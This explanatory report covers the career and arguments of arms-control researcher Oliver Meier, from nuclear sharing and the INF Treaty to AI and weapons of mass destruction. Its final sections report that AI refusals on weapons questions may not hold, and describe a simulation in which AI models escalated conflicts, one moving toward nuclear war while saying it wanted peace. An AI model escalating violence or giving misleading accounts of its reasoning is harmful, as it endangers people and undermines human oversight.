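# Oliver Meier: career, arms-control research and views on AI

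## Who is Oliver Meier, and what posts has Meier held?

Oliver Meier is a German political scientist who works on the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Meier is Head of Programme for Nuclear and Multilateral Disarmament at the European Leadership Network (ELN), a London-based network and research organisation on European security, and was previously its Policy and Research Director. Earlier, Meier worked at research institutes in London, Hamburg and Berlin, in the office of a member of the German parliament, and for eight years as international correspondent of a US arms-control organisation. The ELN's staff page, *Oliver Meier*, also lists Iran's nuclear programme and European security among Meier's subjects.

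### The field and its institutions

Arms control means the agreements and practices states use to limit their weapons or make their military conduct more predictable. Some of these are treaties with numerical limits, such as New START, which capped the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia until it lapsed in February 2026. Many are less formal, such as a direct line between two capitals for use in a crisis, or talks in which officials explain their nuclear doctrines to each other. Disarmament means reducing weapons, eventually to zero. Nonproliferation covers efforts to stop weapons, or the means to make them, from spreading to more states or groups.

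Specialists group nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as weapons of mass destruction (WMD), but the law treats them differently. Separate conventions ban biological and chemical weapons for every state that joins. The main nuclear treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five members as nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). It obliges these five to work towards disarmament, and the other members renounce nuclear weapons.

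The NPT comes up at almost every stage of Meier's career. Meier (2020) explained how it works in *Zukunft der nuklearen Rüstungskontrolle und des nuklearen Nichtverbreitungsvertrages* ("The future of nuclear arms control and of the nuclear nonproliferation treaty"), a written statement for the Bundestag, the German parliament. The treaty then had 191 members and rested on three pillars: nonproliferation, disarmament, and the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Every five years the members hold a conference to review all three and try to agree on further steps. Their agreements are politically but not legally binding. Four of the first nine conferences (1980, 1990, 2005 and 2015) ended without a result that every member accepted.

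Meier has spent most of a working life at four organisations, some closer to government than others. The Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg (IFSH) is an academic institute that studies the conditions of peace and security. The city of Hamburg finances it, but it sets its own research agenda, according to IFSH's *Review-Bericht Forschungs- und Transferprojekt Rüstungskontrolle und Neue Technologien* (2021), a progress report on one of its projects. Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), the German Institute for International and Security Affairs in Berlin, is also independent, but it is closer to government because its job is to advise the Bundestag and the federal government on foreign and security policy. Its audience also includes the EU, NATO and the United Nations, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's profile,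 *German Institute for International and Security Affairs*.

The Arms Control Association (ACA) is a US non-governmental organisation that publicly argues for arms control, publishes the magazine *Arms Control Today* and holds expert briefings. One briefing, *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, dealt with ways to bring China and the other recognised nuclear powers into new agreements. The ELN does research and uses its membership network, drawn from many countries, to get policymakers talking to one another, sometimes when their governments are barely talking.

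### Early career, to 2005

Meier earned a doctorate in political science at the Free University of Berlin. The ELN and Arms Control Association (ACA) biographies give neither its year nor its subject. Meier then held a fellowship at Stanford University's centre for arms control and international security. *Oliver Meier, International Representative*, an ACA staff biography from Meier's time there, does not date the fellowship either, but its order places Stanford before Meier's job in parliament.

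Meier's first post with firm dates was at the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC) in London, from 1999 to 2002. Meier was first an Arms Control and Disarmament Researcher there and then, it seems, a senior one, since ACA's biography puts "Senior" in brackets before the title. VERTIC is a non-governmental organisation that studies how to check whether states keep their treaty promises. Governments' trust in an agreement depends on this checking, called verification, and the methods vary widely by weapon. For nuclear tests, a worldwide network of stations registers seismic waves and traces of radioactive material. For chemical weapons, inspectors visit declared sites. Warheads are harder to verify because no state wants to show an inspector how its bombs are built. Physicists at IFSH have worked on detectors that would confirm the presence or absence of a nuclear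 weapon from the neutrons and gamma rays it gives off.

Meier worked at VERTIC during a bad period for arms control. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a Cold War agreement with Moscow that limited missile defences. IFSH later counted that withdrawal as part of the first clear weakening of treaty-based arms control, followed by a second wave of withdrawals under the first Trump administration.

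After VERTIC, Meier worked in the Bundestag on the staff of Uta Zapf, a Social Democrat who sat on the foreign affairs committee and chaired its subcommittee on disarmament, arms control and nonproliferation. Neither ACA nor the ELN dates this job, but the ELN places it after VERTIC and before the posts that began in 2005, so it must fall between 2002 and 2005. Meier also worked as a consultant to non-governmental organisations, including the BioWeapons Prevention Project, a civil-society network that monitors the ban on biological weapons, and ACA, which later made Meier its representative.

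The subcommittee invited Meier back as an outside expert for a public hearing on 3 March 2020, for which Meier wrote the statement on the NPT. When a newly elected Bundestag set the subcommittee up again in October 2025, under a longer name, Meier welcomed the news on Bluesky and added that disarmament, arms control and nonproliferation had seldom been more important.

### Two posts at once, 2005 to 2013

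For the next eight years Meier was ACA's International Correspondent and Representative while also working as a senior researcher at IFSH. Meier did the ACA job from Berlin, which gave the Washington organisation someone close to European arms-control issues. As correspondent, Meier reported and analysed arms-control news for *Arms Control Today*. The title of representative suggests that Meier also spoke for the association among European officials and experts.

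Meier's two employers, an advocacy organisation and a research institute in Hamburg, worked together. With BASIC, a think tank in London, they published a series of papers on nuclear policy by officials and researchers. In the ninth, *The Future of NATO's Nuclear Weapons* (2011), Nikel, a German ambassador, explained Germany's approach to the shorter-range US nuclear weapons that remain in Europe. NATO was then reviewing its mix of nuclear and conventional forces. As a correspondent in Berlin who was also on the institute's staff, Meier was well placed to follow that debate from both sides of the Atlantic.

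Meier also wrote a 2006 article on the nuclear deal between the United States and India and a paper on the state of the NPT after the 2010 review conference. Both are listed in *Index of persons Meier, Oliver*, from the catalogue of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation close to the Social Democrats. In February 2013 an EU-backed research consortium on nonproliferation published Meier's paper on how well the European Union had handled the conflict over Iran's nuclear programme. That year Meier also co-edited a book, Meier and Daase (2013), *Arms Control in the 21st Century*, and published an article in the German journal *S+F* on whether arms control was changing its form, Meier (2013), *Gibt es einen Formwandel der Rüstungskontrolle?*

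### SWP, about 2013 to 2019

The ACA and IFSH posts ended in 2013, and Meier then joined SWP in Berlin. The exact date is uncertain, but Meier must have arrived by June 2014, the date of the first SWP paper listed in European Sources Online's catalogue entry, *Meier, Oliver*. That paper discusses what the crisis in Ukraine meant for German arms-control aims. Meier may have come straight from the earlier posts.

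At SWP, Meier rose to deputy head of the International Security division. Project Syndicate's author page, *Oliver Meier*, gives that title alongside an article of 15 February 2017 on a security dialogue between NATO and Russia over the Baltic region. Meier wrote the article with Volker Perthes, then SWP's director. Meier published SWP papers until at least 8 May 2018, when he set out what Germany, France and Britain should do after the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement.

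Meier's audience changed more than the subjects did in the move from ACA to SWP. A correspondent writes for anyone who subscribes, while SWP papers go first to German ministries and members of parliament, who expect them to end with advice they can act on.

### IFSH again, from November 2019

Meier's second period in Hamburg began on 1 November 2019, according to the staff list in IFSH's progress report, which has Meier on the project from that day. This is the best-documented date in Meier's career. Work on one volume, about disarmament under the NPT, continued through the move. Meier edited it with three colleagues, and SWP and King's College London published it jointly in December 2019.

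Meier joined the largest project in the institute's history, a study of arms control and new technologies funded by the German Foreign Office. The ministry funded it partly because Germany was short of arms-control researchers. Their number had been shrinking for years as older members retired and money and career prospects declined, and the Bundestag had lost expertise too. The project therefore recruited mainly scholars who had just finished a doctorate or were about to, but Meier had already worked in the field for twenty years. According to the project's report, this additional appointment allowed it to take on the control of chemical weapons. The report also calls Meier one of the leading German experts on arms control, though the project's own staff wrote it, for a review that the Foreign Office had set up.

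Meier won a grant from the German Foundation for Peace Research to study how to hold users of chemical weapons to account. The grant ran from February 2021 to April 2022. At the same time, Meier worked on the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, which Germany has not joined, and on the options it left Germany and its European partners.

Meier's departure date from IFSH is less clear. The staff list, printed in May 2021, shows no end date. The grant ran for another year, and the Foreign Office money for the project was due to last until the end of 2022. Meier may have left around then, but this is only a guess.

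### The European Leadership Network

By 5 May 2024 Meier was Policy and Research Director of the European Leadership Network (ELN). The ELN's older biography of Meier, online by that date, lists IFSH as the previous employer, so Meier moved from Hamburg to the ELN between May 2021 and May 2024.

Meier's post at the European Leadership Network (ELN) changed from Policy and Research Director to Head of Programme between 17 November 2025 and 30 April 2026. The ELN was still using the director's title in October 2025, when it promoted a commentary by Meier on Europe and the end of New START. Meier's Bluesky profile gave the same title in mid-November, with Berlin as the place of work, and the older biography was still on the ELN's website on 17 November. By 30 April, the ELN had replaced it with one that calls Meier Head of Programme and "former Policy and Research Director". The new biography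 gives no reason for the change.

The programme Meier now heads works for lasting reductions in nuclear and other weapons, and on the treaties and institutions those reductions depend on. The European Leadership Network's page for the programme, *Nuclear and Multilateral Disarmament*, describes a mix of research, high-level dialogue and direct work with decision-makers. In one of the programme's recent commentaries, Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, warns of that organisation's funding crisis, which arose when the United States withheld its contribution. Others mark thirty years since the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature and make the case for keeping the ban. Meier also published a commentary under the new title in June 2026, on AI companies and the risk of nuclear war.

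Besides holding the ELN post, Meier belongs to the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of German, Russian and US experts. *Prof. Dr. Götz Neuneck*, IFSH's staff page for the commission's coordinator, describes the group as concerned with the future of nuclear arms control. In February 2026, as New START ran out, the commission published a joint statement, *Restraint After New START*, which Meier signed as a senior commissioner. The other signatories include Daryl Kimball, the executive director of ACA, and Victor Mizin of the Institute of World Economy and International Relations in Moscow.

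## What has Meier argued about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons?

In all these posts, Meier has consistently argued that states that distrust each other can still agree to limit their weapons, and that limits they accept freely last longer than imposed ones. Most of Meier's publications apply this view to a crisis current at the time and end with advice for Germany or its allies. The publications focus mainly on nuclear weapons, occasionally discuss chemical weapons, and mostly mention biological weapons only in passing.

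### Decline or a change of form?

In the 2013 article in *S+F*, Meier asked whether arms control was in crisis and found evidence both ways. Russia had stopped implementing the treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe, and the treaty banning nuclear tests was still not in force 17 years after negotiators finished it. But the United States and Russia had concluded New START in 2010, NPT members had agreed on an action plan the same year, and many states had banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

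Meier argued that the term "arms control" now covered three activities, some faring better than others. Classic arms control, which seeks a balance between rival forces, was in trouble because the United States was so far ahead in military spending (about 40 percent of the world total in 2011), missile defence and long-range precision weapons. Nonproliferation agreements were struggling to keep up as sensitive technology spread through a globalised economy. Humanitarian arms control, which aims to reduce suffering during and after civil wars, was doing best. Its supporters had won the bans on mines and cluster munitions despite resistance from China, Russia and the United States, by dropping the usual rule that everyone must agree.

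In *Arms Control in the 21st Century Between Coercion and Cooperation*, Meier and Daase (2013) asked whether coercion was replacing mutual agreement. The older idea of arms control comes from the scholar Hedley Bull, who defined it as cooperation between antagonistic states in military affairs. Under New START, for example, the United States and Russia accepted the same ceilings and let each other inspect. Coercive arms control restricts the weapons of particular states without their consent, and the states imposing the restrictions accept no limits in return. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, which Washington justified as a way to remove weapons of mass destruction, is the extreme case. Contributors to the book also examined sanctions and the Proliferation Security Initiative, a US-led arrangement for intercepting suspect shipments.

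In the article, though, Meier did not count coercion as arms control. He argued that lawful, proportionate and effective force or sanctions could help enforce rules that states had already agreed on, but that in the long run arms control depended on commitments that were voluntary, reciprocal and open to all. The disagreement is partly about the definition of a word, but the answer to the article's question depends on it. Sabine Jaberg, who introduced the debate in *S+F*, pointed out that under the wider definition even the Iraq war would count as arms control. Arms control would then have changed its form, whereas under Meier's definition such a war shows that it has failed.

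### Chemical weapons

Meier's main example of a nonproliferation agreement under strain was the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its members had by then destroyed, under international supervision, over three-quarters of the more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. Meier expected the next problem to come from industry. More than 5,000 modern plants were well suited to misuse because they could switch quickly from one product to another, and most were in the emerging economies of the South. Inspectors hardly checked these plants. China and India feared the burden of more inspections, and the inspection rules could change only by consensus. New chemical and biochemical processes could also produce agents that the inspection system only partly covered. Meier saw similar problems with the technologies behind biological and nuclear weapons.

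The article was less accurate about the use of chemical weapons. Meier wrote that they had little military importance left, and that Syria had hurt its own interests in 2012 by threatening to use them against a foreign intervention, since Western states promptly answered that any use would force them to intervene. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the Western states did not intervene. Under threat of US strikes, Syria joined the convention and gave up its declared stockpile. Coercion had helped to bring about an agreement, whereas Meier's article had given it a role only in enforcing rules already agreed.

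### Advice after Crimea

Three months after Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, Meier (2014) advised the German government, in *The Ukraine Crisis and Control of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, to protect existing arms-control agreements and expect few new ones. The agreements to protect were New START and the 1987 INF Treaty, which barred Washington and Moscow from having land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Meier reasoned that a cancelled treaty was likely to stay cancelled, since nothing had replaced the treaty on conventional forces in Europe after Russia suspended it in 2007.

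Meier also opposed aiming NATO's planned missile defence at Russia. NATO had justified the system by the threat from countries such as Iran, and in 2013 the United States had cancelled the interceptors that would have been fast enough to stop intercontinental missiles. He argued that aiming the system at Russia would therefore protect nobody and would help hardliners in Moscow. Meier wanted Russia kept in the talks on Iran's nuclear programme, and proposed that NATO and Russia both give up exercises with nuclear-capable weapons.

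Ukraine's own history posed a harder problem, because other states might now conclude that security promises were worthless. In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States had promised to respect Ukraine's borders, and Ukraine had given up the Soviet warheads on its territory. Meier thought the damage might stay limited, because Iran and North Korea feared the United States more than Russia, and because Ukraine was a special case. It had inherited its 1,900 strategic warheads, never fully controlled them, and could have kept them only at great cost. He argued that Germany and its partners should stress that Moscow, not the West, had broken its word.

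Some of this advice held up for a while. Russia stayed in the Iran talks, which produced an agreement in 2015, but the INF Treaty ended in 2019 and New START in 2026. In June 2014, Meier wrote that neither side had brought nuclear weapons into the conflict. But later that year, in *Die nukleare Dimension der Ukraine-Krise* ("The nuclear dimension of the Ukraine crisis"), Meier (2014) treated the conflict's nuclearisation as a fact, noted that NATO had not visibly reacted to Russia's threats, and gave priority to direct channels between NATO and Russia.

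### A test in the Baltic

In August 2016, Germany's foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, proposed relaunching arms control across Europe. The United States saw no basis for new talks unless Russia changed course. In *Arms control in Europe*, Perthes and Meier (2017) judged the German plan too ambitious and the US response not ambitious enough. They suggested trying Steinmeier's idea only in the Baltic region.

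NATO's four battalions in Poland and the Baltic states would stay. Talks would begin with each side's worries and move on to practical steps, such as reporting troop movements and exercises, or flying military aircraft with transponders on so that air traffic controllers can see them. Think tanks would discuss military strategy in parallel, ideally in neutral Finland or Sweden. Perthes and Meier argued that NATO risked little because Russia was stronger in the region, so secrecy mainly helped Moscow. They also argued that a Russian refusal to talk would suggest that Moscow wanted to keep the option of surprise. That last inference is somewhat hasty, since a government can refuse talks for many reasons.

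Kacprzyk and Kulesa (2020) supported part of the idea. In *Dilemmas of Arms Control*, a report from an Estonian think tank, they recommended a dialogue of regional experts, but also wanted NATO's north-eastern members to keep raising Russia's failure to reciprocate. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 removed the political basis for the plan. Finland and Sweden then joined NATO, so the plan lost its neutral hosts.

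### After the INF Treaty

On 15 May 2019, with the INF Treaty due to end in August, Meier gave written evidence to the Bundestag's disarmament subcommittee. In *Regionale Stabilität?* ("Regional stability?"), Meier (2019) explained why medium-range missiles are especially dangerous in a crisis. They arrive quickly, and cruise missiles fly low enough to escape radar. The side under attack may also not know whether a missile carries a nuclear or conventional warhead.

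The statement examined a zone west of the Urals in which neither side would deploy such missiles on land. Russia would move its 9M729, the cruise missile that NATO said broke the treaty, out of its European territory, and NATO would station no new missiles as long as Russia complied. Meier acknowledged that the missiles would still exist and that moving them east would make matters worse in Asia. Full verification would require both sides to declare all their land-based missiles in Europe and accept intrusive inspections. Meier thought it more realistic to have a looser system with regular data exchanges and a fixed procedure for resolving disputes, in which a refusal to cooperate would count as a sign of cheating.

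A variant would ban only nuclear-armed missiles from the zone. For this Meier drew on a proposal by Pavel Podvig of the UN's disarmament research institute that inspectors visit the storage sites that are supposed to be empty. Russia could then keep inspectors out of its central warhead stores, though it would have to disclose where the stores are. In the longer term Meier favoured banning all nuclear-armed cruise missiles, which seemed feasible because only France, Russia and the United States then had them.

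Critics in Germany replied that debating such offers would split NATO and so help Russia. Meier answered that a purely military response was unlikely to win over voters in many NATO countries, especially Germany. NATO was also demanding that Russia scrap the 9M729 missile unilaterally, which let Moscow make reciprocal offers that nobody tested. Meier advised a clearly defined offer with a time limit. He dismissed calls to bring China into the treaty, and said Donald Trump's call for this was probably a smokescreen. More than 90 percent of China's land-based missiles were in the range the treaty banned, so China would need a special inducement to give them up.

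NATO did not create the zone. In July 2024, the United States and Germany announced plans to station US medium-range missiles in Germany, without an arms-control offer. Chancellor Olaf Scholz acknowledged the lack of an offer a week later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Averting a New Arms Race in Europe*. Nils Schmid, the Social Democrats' foreign policy spokesperson, wanted to pair the deployment with an arms-control offer but conceded that Russia had shown no willingness to talk in recent years.

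### Withdrawing US nuclear weapons from Europe

Meier's most detailed proposal concerns nuclear sharing, the arrangement under which NATO allies jointly discuss, plan and train for nuclear missions. In 2020 Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey together hosted up to 150 US B61 bombs, about 20 of them at Büchel in western Germany. All the hosts except Turkey provided aircraft to drop the bombs in wartime. That spring Germany's defence ministry announced plans to replace its ageing Tornado jets, some of them with US aircraft certified to carry the bombs. In response, Rolf Mützenich, who led the Social Democrats in the Bundestag, called for the bombs to be removed.

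In *Creating an Opportunity to Withdraw U.S. Nuclear Weapons From Europe*, Fuhrhop, Kühn and Meier (2020) proposed a bargain with Russia, starting with a pause until 2025. Russia would deploy no more land-based, nuclear-capable short- and medium-range missiles in its European part, put its 9M729 missiles into storage that NATO could check, and disclose warhead movements. NATO would deploy no new medium-range missiles on land, keep the modernised B61 bomb out of Europe, and delay opening a missile defence base in Poland. Germany would fly its Tornados a few years longer and wait for the outcome before buying a nuclear-capable successor.

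During the pause Germany would push for three sets of talks. The host countries would discuss whether they still wanted the bombs. NATO would strengthen its conventional defences in the east, beginning with the troops Germany had promised but not fully equipped. NATO would also negotiate with Russia over forces near their border, especially those suited to a surprise attack, and over Russia's roughly 2,000 tactical nuclear warheads. If all this succeeded, the US bombs would leave all five countries together. As an intermediate step, the bombs could return to the United States, with their European bases kept ready for use until Russia had irreversibly removed its tactical weapons from European Russia. If Russia still refused after five years, Germany would probably go on hosting the bombs.

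Each party would gain something. *Teilhabe als Chance* ("Sharing as an opportunity"), an earlier German version by Fuhrhop, Kühn and Meier (2020), presented a possible quid pro quo within NATO, in which the eastern allies would get more conventional protection and Germany would be rid of the US bombs on its territory. Russia would see US nuclear weapons leave Europe, as it had long demanded, and NATO would face fewer Russian ones.

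Defenders of the existing arrangement objected that Russia's conduct left no room for changes, that a German withdrawal would break solidarity with the eastern allies, and that Germany would lose influence over NATO's nuclear policy. Some thought that even debating the arrangement would hand Vladimir Putin a victory. Fuhrhop and colleagues answered the objection about solidarity by ruling out a unilateral German withdrawal. On influence, they argued that Germany could continue to take part in NATO's nuclear planning without hosting bombs.

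They also reported broad agreement in Berlin that other NATO weapons could do anything the bombs could do. NATO would therefore lose little by withdrawing the bombs, but it is also unclear why Russia would give up much in return for weapons of so little military use. Russia had said for years that it would discuss its tactical weapons once the American ones had gone, and the proposal was for NATO to call Moscow's bluff by asking exactly what it would reduce.

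NATO never put the question in that form. The coalition that took office in Berlin in December 2021 kept Germany in nuclear sharing, and after the invasion of Ukraine it chose the US F-35 to carry the bombs. In December 2025, however, Henry Sokolski, a US nonproliferation specialist, and a co-author suggested that US diplomats explore a similar trade. In a letter introducing their Wall Street Journal article, *Maybe Arms Control Does Have a Future* (2025), Sokolski wrote that Russia would move its shorter-range nuclear weapons east of the Urals, under strict verification, and the United States would remove the about 100 it still had on NATO soil.

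### The case for pressure

The sharpest contrast to Meier's approach is a study from SWP, Meier's former institute. In *Deutschland und die Zukunft der nuklearen Rüstungskontrolle* ("Germany and the future of nuclear arms control"), Schneider (2024) called for less cooperation with Russia and more pressure on it. A footnote lists a 2022 article by Meier and others among those calling for more activity but the same cooperative approach, though the study is not a reply to Meier.

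Schneider objects that most German proposals never explain why Russia would agree. Moscow wants a sphere of influence and the withdrawal of US power from Europe. In 2023 it suspended its obligations under New START and made further cooperation depend on a change in US policy towards Ukraine. Schneider thinks such a government accepts limits only when the alternative looks worse, for instance when its rival is about to build weapons it cannot match. Schneider therefore argues that Germany should go ahead with the US missiles while having NATO offer to remove all such missiles from Europe on both sides, or cap them at a low level. Because pressure carries its own risks, Germany should also expand its air defences and support reliable crisis communication between Washington and Moscow.

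Schneider thus rejects the definition Meier chose in 2013 and holds that a state that limits its arsenal because it fears an arms race is still practising arms control. In practice their views are closer than this suggests, since both want Europe free of medium-range missiles and want NATO to make Russia an offer. But Meier and colleagues would have held back new weapons during talks, whereas Schneider would prepare to deploy them to give Russia a reason to talk. Schneider's account better explains why Russia broke the INF Treaty while it was in force. If Russia refuses anyway, though, Schneider's approach leaves Europe with more of the missiles whose short warning times worried Meier in 2019.

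### The NPT in 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, days before a planned round of talks between Iran and the United States. Five days later, Meier called the attack illegal and a catastrophe for nonproliferation in the European Leadership Network's *Containing the non-proliferation damage from Israel's attacks on Iran's nuclear programme* (2025). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, had just declared Iran in breach of its obligations but had found no sign that Iran had revived its old weapons programme.

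Meier argued that using force to stop a country from getting nuclear weapons tends to lead it to build them. Of nine cases in which states attacked a nuclear programme, Meier counted one possible success, Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, Iraq continued its programme in secret. Meier's test is strict because an attack succeeds only if it ends a state's nuclear ambitions, and a defender of such strikes would also count years of delay. Meier also made two arguments that do not depend on this count. Bombing scatters equipment and material, so inspectors can no longer establish what a country has. Other governments could also conclude that openness is dangerous, because the presence of inspectors had not protected Iran.

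The point about inspections soon proved right. After the war, neither the United States nor the IAEA knew where Iran's stocks of fissile material were, according to *Europe should help repair the damage to non-proliferation and international law*, a commentary from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Iran also became less willing to work with the agency, as the European Leadership Network's *The non-proliferation outlook after the twelve-day war* recorded.

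Meier wanted European governments to condemn the attack, help both sides find a way out and defend the nonproliferation institutions. He also thought they had to decide whether nuclear weapons were an asset or a liability. In 2014 he had worried about the lesson Iran and North Korea might draw from Ukraine. Now European officials were speculating openly about nuclear options of their own while telling Iran to dismantle its programme, which he thought must look absurd to Iran.

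Before the NPT Review Conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026, *Network reflections* (Ajudeonu, Baldus and colleagues, 2026) set out its contributors' hopes for the meeting. Writing on Europe, Meier and Jana Baldus, a colleague at the ELN, raised the same charge of double standards. They wrote that Europeans were asking China to be more open about its arsenal while France was becoming less open about its own. They argued that Europeans should criticise every attack on nuclear facilities, whether by Russia in Ukraine or by the United States and Israel in Iran. They also wanted Washington and Moscow to keep to the New START limits, although the treaty had lapsed.

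In *ELN reflections*, Meier and Baldus (2026) gave separate assessments from New York halfway through the conference. Meier focused on the treaty's longer decline rather than the quarrels over Iran. He argued that Russia and the United States now preferred spheres of influence to common rules and no longer tried to solve problems through the treaty. For example, Washington accused China of breaking the nuclear test ban but ignored proposals for clarifying the charge. Nobody had filled the gap the United States left. Meier thought the EU was best placed to do so, and its 27 members had agreed on a sensible joint position, but they were divided and afraid of antagonising the Trump administration. Without a collective effort, he expected the treaty's "slow drift into irrelevance" to speed up. Baldus criticised delegates' relief that the conference had not collapsed at the start, saying that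 "not failing" was too low a standard.

The conference did not meet even that standard. It ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the previous two had. Menton (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment's *Strategic Europe* blog, traced the breakdown to wording about Iran's nuclear programme and noted that European governments were once again left to express regret.

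## How did AI and other emerging technologies enter Meier's work?

AI came into Meier's work late. In the 2013 article in *S+F*, Meier named future military technologies as one of the strains on arms control, but over the next decade Meier published mainly on missiles, warheads and poison gas, while colleagues at IFSH and the ELN studied the new technologies. Meier wrote about AI at length in a June 2024 article for a German government conference on AI and weapons of mass destruction.

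### Colleagues' research at IFSH and the ELN

In November 2019, Meier joined the IFSH project on arms control and new technologies, which had begun that January. The German Foreign Office gave the project about 3.98 million euros for its first four years. After a favourable review, the ministry renewed the grant until 2026, according to IFSH's leaflet *Research and Transfer Project Arms Control and Emerging Technologies*.

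Meier does not seem to have worked on AI there. IFSH assigned him to the part that dealt with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In the part on emerging technologies, the physicist Christian Alwardt studied how armed forces use AI, for instance to interpret the growing amount of data from their sensors. Neil Renic, a political scientist, studied the best time to regulate a new weapon, drawing on past successes such as the rules on blinding lasers.

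Still, the project dealt with questions that reappear in Meier's 2024 article. In 2020 the team organised a discussion for the Foreign Office on how new technologies could help verify arms-control agreements. The team also observed in its progress report that civilian companies, rather than armed forces, now drove innovation, and that nonproliferation policy would have to take these companies into account.

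The European Leadership Network (ELN) began its own project in 2020, before Meier arrived. Most research had looked at one technology at a time, but the ELN wanted to know how many technologies changing at once would affect nuclear decisions. *Nuclear and New Technologies*, the ELN's web page on the work, names Katarzyna Kubiak as the project's leader and the Arms Control Association, Meier's former employer, as the partner for arms-control options. In one exercise, 20 former senior officials, including NATO secretaries general, worked through a worst-case scenario. They concluded that the technologies would add uncertainty and leave less time to decide, and that decision-makers did not understand them well enough. They also wanted a human to stay involved in any nuclear decision.

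### The Berlin article

The German Federal Foreign Office held its conference on AI and weapons of mass destruction in Berlin on 28 June 2024, the third in a series on technology and arms control. It invited 190 experts from research, industry and diplomacy, and considered the debate on the subject still to be at an early stage, according to its *Rethinking Arms Control* (2024). Fernando Arias, head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), was one of the two opening speakers.

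The ELN published Meier's article for the conference a day before the event. In *The fast and the deadly*, Meier (2024) argued that AI strengthens trends that were already making weapons of mass destruction more important. In his view, AI speeds up their development, makes them accessible to people who lack the necessary knowledge, and makes their use more likely. The evidence for these three claims is uneven.

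### Faster development

Meier's example for nuclear weapons was fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Making it still takes large, expensive plants, but AI could help a state run them more efficiently.

Meier was more worried about chemical and biological weapons. Testing what a substance does to the body normally takes long and costly laboratory work, but AI can predict the effect, even for substances nobody has made. Meier also quoted the OPCW's head, who warned that AI makes it quicker to find new ways of producing known poisons. New production methods matter because export controls and inspections depend partly on monitoring particular ingredients.

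As evidence, Meier cited a well-known paper in which a drug company used its AI software to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them as usual. The software produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours. Meier wrote that these were "likely more toxic than publicly known chemical warfare agents". That overstates the result. The 40,000 were all the molecules that passed the researchers' threshold, and the software predicted only some of them to be more toxic than known agents. Nobody made any of the molecules, according to *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), King's College London's announcement of the paper.

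One of the paper's co-authors, Filippa Lentzos of King's College, later urged caution about such findings. In *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025), a collection of briefing papers for EU governments, Lentzos pointed out that scientists would still have to test the predicted molecules, and that no data yet showed AI producing more harmful agents in practice. Marc-Michael Blum, who wrote the chapter on chemical weapons, recalled an objection from 2022 that inventing a new agent would probably waste resources because existing ones are toxic enough. Blum did think AI could help a weapons programme in other ways, but there were no real cases from which to judge how much.

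The claim is better supported for states than for terrorists. For *Revolution or Evolution?* (2025), a study sponsored by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Bajema and Zarka spent a year surveying and interviewing specialists on all three kinds of weapon. The specialists expected states with their own experts and secret data to gain the most. Even these states may gain little, because weapons designers solved many of the technical problems decades ago. Bajema and Zarka therefore described the change so far as an evolution that needs watching, not yet a revolution.

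### Easier access

Meier worried that AI could advise people who have no weapons programme. AI companies had instructed their models to refuse questions about building such weapons, but Meier did not expect these limits to hold. In future, the larger problem might be the spread of the models themselves or of the technology for building them. Export controls work best on physical goods, but a model is software that people can copy. Meier added that only a fraction of the money spent on AI models went into their safety and security.

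Blum added that refusals are unreliable partly because much chemical knowledge has peaceful uses, so a model may be unable to distinguish a farmer's question about spraying pesticides from a terrorist's.

The main objection is that information is only one of the obstacles. Islamic State had considerable resources, but the sulphur mustard it produced was of poor quality and the group never used it with much success. Lentzos made a similar point about biological weapons, whose makers have to learn through long trial and error how to keep living organisms stable at every stage of production. If the work were as easy as many policymakers assume, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded.

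Bajema and Zarka also wrote that few non-state groups have gone beyond an interest in such weapons, and that most attackers stay with methods they know. Conventional weapons are much easier to get and control. A beginner who uses a public AI model may be unable to tell its correct answers from its mistakes.

These are good reasons to expect few attempts. But they depend partly on what the models of 2024 and 2025 could do, and models have become far more capable since. A model that could correct a beginner's errors step by step would provide some of the practical skill that Lentzos regarded as the main barrier, though the beginner would still need the materials and the wish to kill people. Meier's claim therefore seems plausible as a warning but unproven as a description of 2024.

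### AI in nuclear command and control

Meier's claim about use formally covers all three kinds of weapon, but the argument is almost entirely about nuclear ones. It starts with the systems a state uses to detect an attack, weigh its response and pass on orders. AI can help spot incoming missiles by going through warning data much faster than people can. It can also help plan a strike.

States reveal little about how they use AI for either purpose, so each may fear that a rival is preparing a disarming strike, an attack meant to destroy its nuclear weapons before it can fire them. That fear gives a government reason to speed up its own decisions, which gives its rivals reason to do the same. In a crisis, officials might also rely too much on systems fed with incomplete or manipulated data. Meier thought systems trained for military use might favour fighting over avoiding war, which would make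 a crisis harder to calm.

There is some evidence for this last concern. In the EU collection, Alice Saltini discussed a simulation in which five AI models tended to escalate conflicts. Saltini was a policy fellow at the ELN when Meier wrote the article and spoke at the Berlin conference. One model moved towards nuclear war, and the explanation it generated was that it wanted peace. The researchers had not adapted the models, and Saltini thought further training could probably change the behaviour, though nobody could be sure how a model would act in a situation unlike its training. The tendency therefore does not depend on military training, so Meier's explanation is incomplete, although this hardly reduces the problem.

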